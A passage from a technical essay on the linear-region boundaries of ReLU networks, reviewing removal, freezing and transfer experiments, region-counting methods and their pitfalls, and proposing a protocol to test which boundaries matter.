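- If networks with the same seed agree after training on different halves of the data, they may have inherited the boundaries from their initial weights.
- If networks with different seeds agree after training on the same data, individual training examples may have fixed the boundaries.
- If networks with different seeds agree after training on separate halves of the data, the boundaries probably reflect the task.

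Slightly changing a trained network's weights would test whether a tolerance of 1% is reasonable. If changes too small to affect accuracy move the largest jumps by 3% of a segment, separate runs can't be expected to agree within 1%. The changes should be proportional to each unit's weights, since a fixed change moves the boundary of a unit with small weights much further.

The same recordings could help settle whether trained networks mostly learn smooth curves or thresholds, which Vaintrob's drawing program leaves open. If a network approximates a sine curve closely, its jumps in slope in the middle tenth of the interval from 0 to π must add up to about −0.31 for every seed, but their individual positions can vary. If it learns |x − 0.3|, the jump of 2 must be at 0.3 for every seed. Agreement between seeds on the total jump in each stretch of a segment should therefore be high in both cases,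 while agreement on exact positions should be high for thresholds and close to chance for smooth functions.

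## Removing, freezing and adding boundaries

A network's answers might not depend on a boundary even if that boundary separates two classes, reappears under every seed and helps a decoder identify the input. Testing for this dependence requires changing the boundary and measuring the network's behaviour again. Researchers have removed boundaries by making units linear, frozen activation patterns while retraining the other weights, and added boundaries during training. What these experiments can show depends largely on whether the remaining weights can adjust afterwards.

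### Removal with and without retraining

Linearising a unit means replacing its ReLU with a linear function, such as the pre-activation z. Consider a network that computes |x − 0.3| as ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(0.3 − x), with two units that both switch at 0.3. If we linearise the second unit, the network computes ReLU(x − 0.3) + 0.3 − x. The output is still correct below 0.3 but is zero above it, so at x = 1 it falls from 0.7 to 0.

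Retraining can repair this damage completely by doubling the output weight of the remaining ReLU. The network then computes 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + 0.3 − x, which equals |x − 0.3| again. But if we linearise both units, the network can compute only affine functions, which all differ from the target by at least 0.21 somewhere between 0 and 1.

Removing a unit's nonlinearity without retraining therefore measures how much the finished network relies on it. Retraining after the removal tests whether the network can learn to work without it. In the example, the network relies on each unit, but retraining could make up for the loss of either one. The network would still need a boundary at 0.3. The large removal studies all let the weights keep training, so they are evidence about which nonlinearities networks can learn to work without.

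### A network with a tenth of its ReLUs

Some of the most extensive removal experiments come from cryptography. In private inference, a company's model processes a customer's data while both the data and the model stay encrypted. The linear operations are fast, but each ReLU requires a slow cryptographic procedure. In *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference*, Cho, Joshi and colleagues (2022) measured 0.021 seconds per 1,000 ReLUs. A ResNet-18 applies about 490,000 ReLUs to a small image, one for each channel at each position, so the ReLUs alone would take about ten seconds.

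To remove most of them, Cho and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a trained network by

c·ReLU(z) + (1 − c)·z

with a separate c for each one. A value of 1 gives an ordinary ReLU and a value of 0 gives a linear unit. In between, the boundary remains where it is but c multiplies its gradient jump. They trained the weights and the values of c together, with a penalty that pushed c towards zero, until few enough values exceeded 0.01. They then set those values to 1 and the rest to 0, and fine-tuned the weights for 100 passes through the data, using the original network's outputs as additional targets.

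The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| ReLUs kept | Share of the original | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| about 490,000 | 100% | 76.95% |
| 49,900 | 10% | 73.75% |
| 24,900 | 5% | 70.05% |
| 15,000 | 3% | 67.17% |
| 12,900 | 2.6% | 66.53% |

Removing nine tenths of the ReLUs lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because the original network did not get the extra fine-tuning. A full network fine-tuned in the same way would be a better control. *Learning to Linearize Deep Neural Networks for Secure and Efficient Private Inference* (2023), a later paper, reports up to 9.6 times fewer ReLUs on CIFAR-10 with accuracy similar to that of the best existing methods.

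Cho and colleagues also tried setting the output of the removed units to zero instead of making them linear. With fewer than 50,000 ReLUs left, zeroing gave much lower accuracy. Zeroing a unit removes both its boundary and the linear information it passed on. A unit can therefore be important even if its boundary is not, and experiments that delete whole units will tend to overstate how much the boundaries matter. The comparison with pruning, which deletes whole channels, supports this. The better of two pruning methods needed about four times as many ReLUs to reach the same accuracy.

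The boundaries that remain are not necessarily ones the trained network already relied on. Cho and colleagues got competitive results when they started the procedure from random weights, although starting from a trained network did better at all but one of the budgets they tried.

When 100,000 to 300,000 ReLUs were left, the algorithm had made most of layers 1–4 linear and kept most of the ReLUs in layers 13–16. Cho and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on an upper bound on how many arbitrary training points a network can fit. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50,000 and 5,000 units and a budget of 10,000 ReLUs, the bound is highest with 7,500 ReLUs in the first layer (15% of its units) and 2,500 in the second (50%). The bound therefore explains why a wide early layer should lose a larger share of its ReLUs, but not why it should become almost entirely linear,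 since the first layer still keeps three times as many ReLUs as the second.

A ReLU's position within a block of layers can also matter. *EraseReLU* (2017) reported that removing the last ReLU in each block of a convolutional network made training easier, but treated the ReLU in the middle of a block as essential for performance.

### Removing boundaries early or late in training

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, tested whether a network that can lose its nonlinear units after training needed them during training. They gave each whole channel, rather than each position, an adjustable slope for negative pre-activations. The slope started at 0, as in a ReLU, and a penalty pushed it towards 1, where the channel is linear. Once the slope passed 0.99, they fixed the channel as linear. The remaining channels counted as nonlinear even if they were no longer full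 ReLUs. A channel with a slope of 0.9, for example, has only a tenth of the gradient jump of a ReLU with the same weights.

They trained each network normally, linearised many of its channels during 30 further passes through the data, and recorded which ones were linear. They then trained new networks from scratch with the same number of linear channels, in the same places, shuffled within each layer, or shuffled across the whole network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for the new networks.

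| Data and network | Before removal | After removal | From scratch, same places | Shuffled within layers | Shuffled across network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 without residual connections | 84.8 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet110 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
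| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 without residual connections | 56.7 | 54.8 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 47.0 |

(Residual connections carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output.)

On CIFAR-10, a network trained without the extra nonlinear channels did about as well as one that lost them after training. On CIFAR-100 it did worse, by 1.5 points with residual connections and 9.5 without. Some boundaries therefore helped during training even though the trained network could lose them with little loss of accuracy. Sandbrink and colleagues' teacher–student experiments had a similar result: students with just enough units often failed to learn all of the teacher's boundaries. A network with spare units has more chances to learn the boundaries it needs, even if it can lose the rest later.

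Shuffling the linear channels within a layer made little difference, but this does not show that the positions of trained boundaries are unimportant. A layer's channels all start with random weights, so they are largely interchangeable before training. Shuffling across layers is more informative. On CIFAR-10, the network without residual connections lost almost 8 points under this shuffle, so the number of nonlinear channels in each layer mattered for that network.

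Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff also linearised about 80% of a ResNet56's channels at different points during training. The later they did this, the better the final accuracy, with the largest differences in the first 15 passes through the data and on the harder data sets. They found the same pattern when they made every ReLU linear in a small transformer that translated German into English. Removing the ReLUs early made test perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next word) worse, and the timing mattered most in the first 20 passes. The transformer's attention blocks are still nonlinear without ReLUs, so this experiment does not show that language models can do without nonlinearity.

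Pinson et al. (2024), in *Exploring the Development of Complexity over Depth and Time*, report that some layers start out effectively linear and become nonlinear during training, with the deeper layers changing first. If so, many units contribute little nonlinearity at the start but can still become nonlinear when the task requires it. Early removal may therefore do its damage by fixing these units as linear, which prevents the later change.

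Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff measure how much nonlinearity is left by following random routes from the network's input to its output and counting the nonlinear channels along each one. At each residual block, a route is equally likely to go through the layers or skip them. A ResNet56 starts with an average of about 28 nonlinear channels per route. After linearisation, one network averaged 2.7 and still classified 90.59% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Another averaged 3.1 and had an accuracy of 67.64% on CIFAR-100.

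They repeated the procedure, with the same penalty per channel, on networks 0.25 to 2.38 times the usual width. The number of nonlinear channels left in each layer was roughly the same at every width, so the widest networks lost the largest share. This agrees with Gamba and colleagues' finding that neighbouring regions become more alike as networks grow wider. A stronger penalty would remove more channels but reduce accuracy further, so the number left is not a strict minimum for the task.

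### When a linear unit also has a different scale

Linearising a unit by replacing ReLU(z) with z removes its boundary, but it also turns outputs of zero into negative numbers, which lowers the unit's average output and increases its spread. Later layers may then perform badly because their inputs differ in scale from those in training, rather than because a boundary is missing.

The last column of the table gives the size of this effect for a unit whose pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution, calculated as the average squared difference between the replacement and the original output.

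| Output of the unit | Mean | Variance | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5z + 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.25 | 0.091 |
| 0.584z + 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.098 |

Replacing the ReLU with z almost triples the variance and disturbs the output as much as deleting the unit would. The best-fitting affine function, 0.5z + 0.399, also removes the boundary but disturbs the output less than a fifth as much. A slightly steeper line preserves the mean and variance. An experiment without retraining should therefore use an affine replacement fitted to the unit's outputs on real data. If the network uses batch normalisation, the experiment should also recompute the stored means and variances afterwards.

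A further control replaces ReLU(z) with |z| instead of z. This changes the unit's output by the same amount on the same inputs, but in the opposite direction. It also keeps the boundary and doubles the gradient jump there. If accuracy falls as much with |z| as with z, the drop may come from the size of the disturbance rather than the missing boundary. The control is imperfect because doubling the jump could itself do harm, but a large difference between the two results would be informative.

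The objection applies less strongly to the experiments by Cho and colleagues and by Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff. Their networks kept training during and after the removal, so the later weights could adapt to any change of scale. But this training also lets the remaining units compensate for the removed ones. Replacing the same units with fitted affine functions, without retraining, would show how much the network had depended on the original units.

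### Freezing the activation pattern

Whether the activation patterns carry what a network has learned is a different question, and it calls for an experiment on all the boundaries at once. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separated the patterns from the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is a sum over all the paths that lead from an input coordinate through one unit in each layer to the output. Each path contributes

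(input coordinate) × (1 if every unit on the path is on, otherwise 0) × (product of the weights on the path)

In an ordinary network, the same weights determine both which units are on and how much each path contributes. Lakshminarayanan and Singh split these roles between two networks with the same architecture. The first receives the input and determines the on/off states. The second uses those states in place of its own and produces the output. They could freeze the first network, which fixes every boundary, and train the second from new random weights.

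If trained boundaries were no better than random ones, training the network before freezing it should make no difference. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared frozen patterns from trained and untrained networks with ordinary training, using two versions of gradient descent, SGD and Adam. Each accuracy in the table is the average of the best test accuracies from five runs. The last column shows what share of the accuracy gap between random patterns and ordinary training the trained patterns closed.

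| Data and network | Optimiser | Frozen random patterns | Frozen trained patterns | Ordinary ReLU training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
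| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling | SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling | Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

In the networks with average pooling (which averages each channel over all image positions before the final layers), the trained patterns raised accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points. The weights that produce the output started from scratch in both cases, so the difference must come from the patterns. This is the strongest evidence so far that the arrangement of a network's boundaries contains much of what the network has learned. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the patterns store almost all of the useful information. That fits the pooled networks well, but in the other networks the trained patterns closed 51% to 86% of the gap.

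They also froze patterns from different stages of a 60-pass training run. Patterns from after 10 passes gave about 72% accuracy, compared with 67% for random patterns, and accuracy rose with each later stage to 79.43% at the end. Srivastava and colleagues had found that few units switch state for a given image after the first few passes. The two studies used different networks, but if both findings hold generally, the relatively few late changes contribute a good deal to accuracy.

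Even with random patterns, whose boundaries had learned nothing, training the weights gave 67% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from random guessing. Random boundaries may be nearly sufficient for shallow networks. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite 2019 experiments by Fiat and colleagues in which ordinary networks with one hidden layer only marginally outperformed networks with separate gates on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

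A larger number of random boundaries might also do better than 67%. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compare their results with a method by Arora and colleagues (2019) that calculates what an infinitely wide convolutional network would learn. The boundaries of such a network do not move during training, yet it reaches 77.43% on CIFAR-10. The finite network with trained boundaries scores only about 3 points higher, although the two networks differ in other ways. Moving the boundaries may help partly because it lets a narrow network do what a very wide one can do with random boundaries.

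The second network also differs from an ordinary ReLU network, because a unit with a separate gate doesn't always output zero at its boundary. If a gate opens at x = 0.3 and the second network's pre-activation is 2x + 1, the unit's output jumps from 0 to 1.6. Networks with random and trained patterns both have such jumps, so comparing them with each other is fair, but comparing either with an ordinarily trained network is less exact.

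The result also doesn't show how the original network used its patterns. On MNIST, a simple vote among images with similar patterns classifies about as accurately as the network, so a retrained network could succeed partly by decoding the class from the patterns. A useful further control would be to use patterns from a network trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the benefit depends on the labels.

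### Copying boundaries and discarding unused regions

Another way to test whether boundaries encode what a network has learned is to transfer them to a different network. Heo and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer via Distillation of Activation Boundaries Formed by Hidden Neurons*, trained a student network to match whether a teacher's units were on or off, instead of the sizes of their outputs. An on/off state has no useful gradient, so they penalised the student's pre-activation until it was on the same side of zero as the teacher's, by a fixed margin. If a teacher unit's pre-activation is 0.01, the student's must be positive by at least that margin, whereas a student trained to copy outputs could output zero with almost no error. The method therefore emphasises inputs near a boundary, to which ordinary output copying gives little weight.

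Students trained this way did better than students trained with earlier transfer methods. This improvement does not show that the exact positions of the boundaries matter, because copying the on/off states also transfers information about the input. The most useful comparison for testing learned structure would be with students that copy the boundaries of an untrained teacher.

Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *TropEx*, took a finished network and kept only the affine functions of regions that contain training data. The method uses the fact that any continuous piecewise-linear function is the difference between two maxima, each taken over a set of affine functions. For a simple case with one maximum, let

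f = max(0, x − 1, 3x − 5)

which has boundaries at x = 1 and x = 2. If all the training data lie below 1 or above 2, no example uses the middle piece, x − 1. Discarding it leaves max(0, 3x − 5), which has a single boundary at x = 5/3. The outputs at the training points stay the same, but at x = 1.9 the output falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

Test accuracy then shows whether a network relies on the affine functions of regions without training examples to classify new inputs. The reduced function agrees with the original network on the training data, so any difference in test accuracy must come from the discarded functions and the boundaries that moved when they were removed. Trimmel and colleagues found that convolutional and fully connected networks differed considerably in how they used linear regions to generalise.

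The clustering experiments in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* simplify a network in a related way, by replacing its many local functions with a few averages of them. Both methods change what the network computes without changing its hidden units, so they test how much whole regions matter rather than how much any one unit's boundary does.

### Adding boundaries near the data

If extra boundaries near the data help a network learn, adding them should improve its performance. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes networks that have exponentially many regions from the start and keep them during training. On simple test problems, their errors were orders of magnitude lower than those of ordinary networks of the same size, and they also performed better during pretraining on ImageNet.

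A network with exponentially many regions must have unusual weights, like those of the sawtooth network, and these weights could help for reasons other than the number of regions. Giving a network such weights changes both the number of boundaries and their placement, so an improvement does not show which change is responsible.

Wei and colleagues propose a milder change, region seeding, which penalises large pre-activations. The penalty is strongest in the early layers and at the start of training, and falls steadily to zero by the end. They tested it on ImageNet with two ResNets, a VGG-19 without batch normalisation and a vision transformer, using three random seeds for each and changing nothing else in the training procedure.

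All four networks learned faster at first with the penalty. The gap then narrowed, and final accuracy was about the same as without the penalty or slightly higher. When Wei and colleagues kept the penalty at full strength throughout training, final accuracy was lower than when they let it decline. Pushing boundaries towards the data therefore seems to speed up early learning more than it improves final accuracy, though the boundaries may not be the cause of either effect.

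Linear-region boundaries may not explain the faster early learning. The vision transformer also learned faster at first, although it uses smooth activation functions and so has no exact boundaries. Wei and colleagues do not attribute its improvement to linear regions. A general effect of smaller pre-activations on optimisation could explain the results for all four networks.

A smaller pre-activation also does not guarantee a closer boundary, because the unit's weights may have shrunk. In a small network trained on random points, Wei and colleagues measured the distances directly and found that boundaries had moved closer to the data. They report no such measurement for the ImageNet networks. A control for these networks could shrink the pre-activations by the same amount without moving the boundaries, for example by rescaling weights.

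### Dispensable boundaries and an essential pattern

Cho and colleagues could remove 90% of a network's ReLUs while losing about 3 points, whereas Lakshminarayanan and Singh's best network lost about 13 points when random patterns replaced the trained ones. These results are compatible, because information spread over many boundaries can survive the loss of most of them.

Suppose each of 1,000 units indicates the correct one of two classes 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and the network decides by majority vote. The vote is almost always right, and removing any single unit makes no noticeable difference. A vote among any 100 of the units is still right about 98% of the time. But if we replace all 1,000 units' boundaries with random ones unrelated to the classes, the vote is right only half the time. The network's accuracy therefore depends entirely on how training arranged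 the boundaries, even though no single boundary is important.

The removal results would also fit a different network, in which performance depends on only 100 units and the other 900 have negligible gradient jumps. Both networks could lose nine tenths of their boundaries with little effect on performance, as long as the experimenter chose the right ones. Removing 900 units at random would distinguish them, because the first network would do just as well with any 100 units, while the second would keep only about ten of its useful ones.

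In Cho and colleagues' experiments, cutting the ReLU budget from 49,900 to 24,900 lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and cutting it again to 12,900 lowered it by another 3.5. This gradual decline hints that ReLUs vary continuously in importance. If accuracy depended only on a fixed core of ReLUs, it should stay level until the budget became too small for the core, then drop sharply. However, the weights adapted at every budget, which could smooth out a sharp drop, and Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff did see accuracy collapse when very little nonlinearity remained.

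Neither kind of experiment has yet given a comparable answer for large language models. The translation experiment removed all of the model's ReLUs at once, and the GPT-2 Large experiment that removed plateaus held the outputs of entire MLP blocks fixed. Both interventions affected thousands of units at the same time, so they cannot show whether a model's behaviour depends on a few particular boundaries or on the combined effect of many.

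## How to test which boundaries matter

To test whether a network depends on a few particular boundaries or on the combined effect of many, researchers need to locate the boundaries, compare them with a baseline, remove some and measure the behaviour, all in the same network. The studies above cover most of these steps, but no single study covers them all. The table lists the steps in a suggested order, with the source of each. Steps marked as proposals combine ideas from several studies, none of which has tried them in this form.

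| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | Proposal |
| 2. Choose segments between real inputs, with controls away from the data | Özkan and Hirsch; Gamba and colleagues |
| 3. Locate every boundary on the segments | Özkan and Hirsch; Gamba and colleagues |
| 4. Compare with an untrained network, the closed-form count and a network trained on shuffled labels | First two: Özkan and Hirsch; first and third: Gamba and colleagues |
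| 5. Weight each boundary by its gradient jump | Measure: Aziznejad and colleagues; ranking units by it: proposal |
| 6. Linearise chosen units and random sets of equal size | Linearising: Cho and colleagues; random sets without retraining: proposal |
| 7. Repeat over seeds and data splits | Özkan and Hirsch |
| 8. Test whether boundaries predict behaviour better than gradient and curvature alone | Proposal, prompted by *On polytopes* |

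### The claim and the segments

A claim that certain boundaries matter is testable only if it specifies the network, the inputs, the behaviour and the rule for picking boundaries before any measurement. For example, one could claim that in a given digit classifier, linearising the ten third-layer units with the largest gradient jumps between 4s and 9s will cause more confusion between the two digits than linearising ten random third-layer units. The claim is false if linearising the random units causes at least as much confusion.

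The tumour study is a good model for choosing segments, because Özkan and Hirsch kept them fixed across seeds and throughout training. Their control segments match the data segments less closely. Two random points in 30 dimensions are typically about 90° apart as seen from the origin, more than two malignant cases and less than a mixed pair, so the control segments start out crossing a different number of boundaries.

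A closer match would be a real segment with the same random rotation about the origin applied to both ends, which preserves its length and its distance from the origin. Gaussian first-layer weights have the same distribution in every direction, so an untrained, fully connected network has the same expected count on both segments. Any difference that appears in training then depends on where the data lie. Rotation scrambles the layout of an image, so convolutional networks need another control, such as the paths that Gamba and colleagues drew between noise images with the same pixel statistics as CIFAR-10.

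A straight line between two photographs passes through blends of the two, which are unlike any real input. Short paths between slightly shifted copies of one image stay closer to the data, so they are needed to study boundary density there. But they rarely reach another class, so studying boundaries between classes requires the longer lines between photographs.

### Exact search along a line

The search that Gamba and colleagues used on their CIFAR paths moves along a segment from one boundary to the next. If a unit's pre-activation is z and changes at rate s along the segment, it will reach zero after a distance of −z/s unless another unit switches first. The search calculates this distance for every unit in a single forward pass, by sending the current point and the direction of travel through the network together.

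The earlier network has first-layer units ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) and a second-layer unit with pre-activation ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1. We start at (−1, 0.5) and move right to (2, 0.5). The three pre-activations are −1, 0.5 and −0.5 at the start, and only the first is changing, at a rate of 1. The nearest boundary is therefore at distance 1, where x1 = 0. Once that unit is on, the second-layer pre-activation also rises at a rate of 1, so it reaches zero at x1 = 0.5. No unit switches after that, so the segment has two boundaries and three pieces. The second boundary can't be calculated from the rates at the starting point, so the search has to recompute the distances after each crossing.

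Özkan and Hirsch work layer by layer instead. They find all the first-layer switches, which cut the segment into cells, then solve for the second-layer switches inside each cell, and so on. Both methods should produce the same list, so running both on a few segments is an easy way to check for programming errors.

The search takes more computation when the line crosses more boundaries. A typical closed path crossed around 78,000 regions of VGG8, so one path took about as many forward passes as 200 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. To save time, Gamba and colleagues processed 1,024 lines at once.

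### Traversing regions, and why nobody can list them all

A line misses whatever lies to either side of it. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe how to find every region inside a small box:

1. Write the starting region as a list of inequalities, one per unit, each giving the sign of that unit's pre-activation.
2. Reverse one inequality and use a linear programme (a standard method for problems with linear constraints) to check whether any input in the box satisfies the new list. If one does, the new list describes a neighbouring region.
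3. Do this for every unit, then repeat from each new region until no unvisited neighbours remain.

In deeper networks, the traversal handles one first-layer region at a time because the inequalities for later layers change whenever a unit in an earlier layer switches. Xu and colleagues prove that it finds every region in the box.

One of their networks had two inputs and 20 hidden units, which allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 conceivable activation patterns. Only 91 of these occurred in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Checking 20 possible neighbours for each of the 91 regions takes at most 1,820 linear programmes, and skipping units whose boundaries miss the square reduces that number further.

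This makes traversal useful around a single input, but not for the whole input space. A single layer with one ReLU for each of d input dimensions has 2^d regions, which is about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Even with 100 dimensions, listing the regions at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero, 2024) presents an exact algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the input dimension and the number of regions. Vaintrob argues in *On polytopes* that this description is misleading because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the dimension. The algorithm may well do little work per region, but enumerating 10^236 regions would still be infeasible. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) also reports that the number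 of regions determines the running time, and that any reasonably sized network requires parallel computation.

Counting the regions without listing them is no easier in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for all such networks. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the regions of a particular trained network could be easier to count.

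Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. Balestriero found that it locates large regions efficiently, but the computation needed to find small ones grows exponentially with the input dimension. In ten dimensions, a region one-tenth as wide as the space in each dimension fills one ten-billionth of the volume, so a random point will almost never land in it. But the test only needs the boundaries near or between real inputs.

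### How counts go wrong

Recording activation patterns at evenly spaced points along a line and counting the changes is simpler than exact search, but it can miss regions narrower than the spacing. If the boundaries lie at random along the line, a grid with an average of one point per region misses about 37% of the regions. Ten points per region miss 5%, and a hundred miss 0.5%. If the count keeps rising as the grid gets finer, the coarser grids were missing regions.

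A two-dimensional slice through a 784-dimensional space contains only a small part of most gradient jumps. If a jump's direction is unrelated to the slice, the part inside the slice is typically about √(2/784), or 5%, of the jump's full length. For the same reason, a boundary 0.01 from an image typically appears about 0.2 away in the slice, so an image can seem to lie in a large empty region when a boundary is very close. This can be checked by computing the true distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all units. Slices through other images should also give similar results. Vaintrob warns about such pictures in *On polytopes* and admits that the trampoline analogy has the same weakness.

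Humayun and colleagues' method counts the units whose signs differ between the corners of a small neighbourhood. Later layers can distort the neighbourhood so much that its corners no longer outline it. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* reports that this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth in a convolutional network when the radius was large. Halving the radius of a small neighbourhood should roughly halve the number of boundaries that cross it, so a count that changes erratically with the radius is a warning sign. The comparison with exact counts used a radius of 0.001 in a network with a depth of three, so it does not show that the method is accurate for larger neighbourhoods in deeper networks.

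Neighbouring regions can have the same affine function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* gives a six-unit network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has three affine functions, 0, −x and −y, but seven activation patterns, two of which occur only on half-lines with no area. Depending on the definition, the network has three, four, five or seven regions. Where x is positive, crossing y = 0 switches several units, but the output is −y on both sides. The gradient does not change at these boundaries, so a study should report the number of unit switches and the number of gradient changes separately.

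**Numerical tolerance.** Gamba and colleagues' search has a minimum step of 10^−6, so it can miss thinner regions. In Özkan and Hirsch's study, the number of bends equalled the number of switches in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements. The six exceptions came from one trained network, in which a slope changed by about one part in a billion, too little for their test to detect. If the count depends on the tolerance or the numerical precision, some boundaries are too close together or too slight to count reliably. Calculating each jump as D_u · ∇z_u is safer than subtracting two nearly equal slopes.

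### What each baseline rules out

The same network at initialisation shows which boundaries existed before training. For a fully connected network, the closed-form count provides an independent check on the code and the initialisation. Özkan and Hirsch's formula extends to a line at distance h from the origin if we replace A with A + Bh².

The experimenter also needs a network trained on shuffled labels, because neither of these baselines separates learning the categories from fitting the training data. Suppose that segments between classes cross 70 boundaries at initialisation, 90 after training on shuffled labels and 95 after training on correct ones. Correct labels account for only 5 of the increase of 25. The two trained networks should have similar training losses. Shuffled labels take longer to fit, so the network trained on them would be at an earlier stage after the same number of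 updates. With batch normalisation, the untrained network also needs means and variances computed from the data.

### An example with eleven pieces

After counting the boundaries, the next step is to weight each one by how much the slope changes there. For example, suppose a network with a single input between −1 and 1 has an output with ten breakpoints, and so eleven linear pieces. If the slope jumps by 2 at 0 and by 0.02 at each of the other nine breakpoints, the jumps add up to 2.18, and the breakpoint at 0 accounts for 92% of that total.

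A breakpoint at c with jump j comes from a term j·ReLU(x − c). We can linearise it by replacing the term with its chord, the straight line that agrees with the term at −1 and 1. The term is 0 at −1 and j(1 − c) at 1. The gap between the two is widest at c, where the term is still 0 and the chord has reached j(1 − c)(1 + c)/2. The replacement therefore changes the output by at most

|j|(1 − c²)/2

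| Breakpoints removed | Pieces left | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The one at 0 | 10 | 1 |
| One small one | 10 | at most 0.01 |
| All nine small ones | 2 | at most 0.09 |

Removing the nine small breakpoints eliminates nine pieces but changes the output less than a tenth as much as removing the large one. The change approaches 0.09 only if all nine are close to 0 and bend the function in the same direction. If they are at ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6, ±0.8 and 0.9, the change is at most about 0.041.

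Whether a change of this size matters depends on which behaviour the claim is about. Suppose all the jumps are positive, the network computes |x| once the small breakpoints are removed, and a classifier labels an input "yes" when the network's output exceeds 0.5. Removing the breakpoint at 0 makes every label "yes", which changes the label on at least half of the interval. Removing the nine small breakpoints changes the label on at most 9% of the interval. If the threshold were −1 instead, every input would be labelled "yes" before and after either removal.

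Comparing against random sets can also mislead. In this example, a random set of nine breakpoints contains the large one 90% of the time, so almost any set without it will look unusually harmless. Random sets are a fair control only if they contain a small share of the units.

### Removing units from a deep network

In a deep network, a segment can cross one unit's boundary several times, and linearising that unit removes all the crossings. Linearising the unit can also move the boundaries of later units. The experiment therefore tests the whole unit rather than a single crossing.

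Rank the units by the total size of their jumps over half of the segments, with each jump divided by the typical spread of the network's output. Linearise the highest-ranked units without retraining, using affine functions fitted to their outputs on real data, and measure the effect on inputs not used in the ranking. Then do the same with 199 random sets of units, each matching the ranked set in the number of units per layer. If the ranked units were no different from the others, linearising them would do more damage than linearising any of the random sets only once in 200 tries.

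Passing this test isn't enough to show learning, because by the formula above a larger jump generally means a larger change in the output, and jumps also vary in size in an untrained network. Removing units in the same way from an untrained network, and measuring the change in its output, shows how much of the effect follows from the formula alone. In the network trained on shuffled labels, one can also count how many memorised labels the network loses. If the gap between removing ranked units and removing random ones is much larger in the network trained on correct labels than in the other two, that would be evidence of learned structure.

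Removing more and more units, starting with the lowest-ranked, tests the opposite possibility, that accuracy depends on many small bends together. If it does, accuracy should start to fall early.

### Repeating the test over seeds and splits

A thousand segments in one network all depend on the same weights, so they are not a thousand independent results. Özkan and Hirsch therefore calculated one change per network for each kind of segment and compared these changes across networks. If training had no consistent effect, the chance of all the networks changing in the same direction would be 1 in 16 with five independent networks and 1 in 512 with ten.

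New splits reuse the same cases, so a general claim also needs a second data set. The seed comparison outlined earlier, a test for large jumps at matching positions, can use the boundaries already recorded on these segments.

### Prediction beyond gradient and curvature

The test of Vaintrob's view outlined earlier compares predictions with and without boundary measurements. One suitable quantity to predict is how far an input has to move before the predicted class changes. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.3, and the lead shrinks by 1 per unit of distance along the chosen direction. The predicted distance from the gradient alone is then 0.3.

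Now suppose that a boundary somewhere within the first 0.2 doubles the rate to 2. A curvature measurement over that distance gives a rise of 1 in the rate. If we treat the rise as gradual, we predict that the class changes at 0.2, wherever the boundary lies. The class actually changes at 0.16 if the boundary is at 0.02, and at 0.24 if it is at 0.18. The boundary's position therefore adds information that this curvature measurement lacks. With many small boundaries along the way, such differences would tend to cancel, as we would expect if the boundaries were noise.

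The starting value and slope along a line, together with every boundary and jump in slope, determine the output exactly. A predictor given all of this would always win, so its success would not show which boundaries matter. The comparison should therefore give one predictor only a few boundary measurements, such as the position and size of the largest jump, and the other an equal number of extra curvature measurements. It should test both on new networks as well as new inputs.

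### What each result would permit

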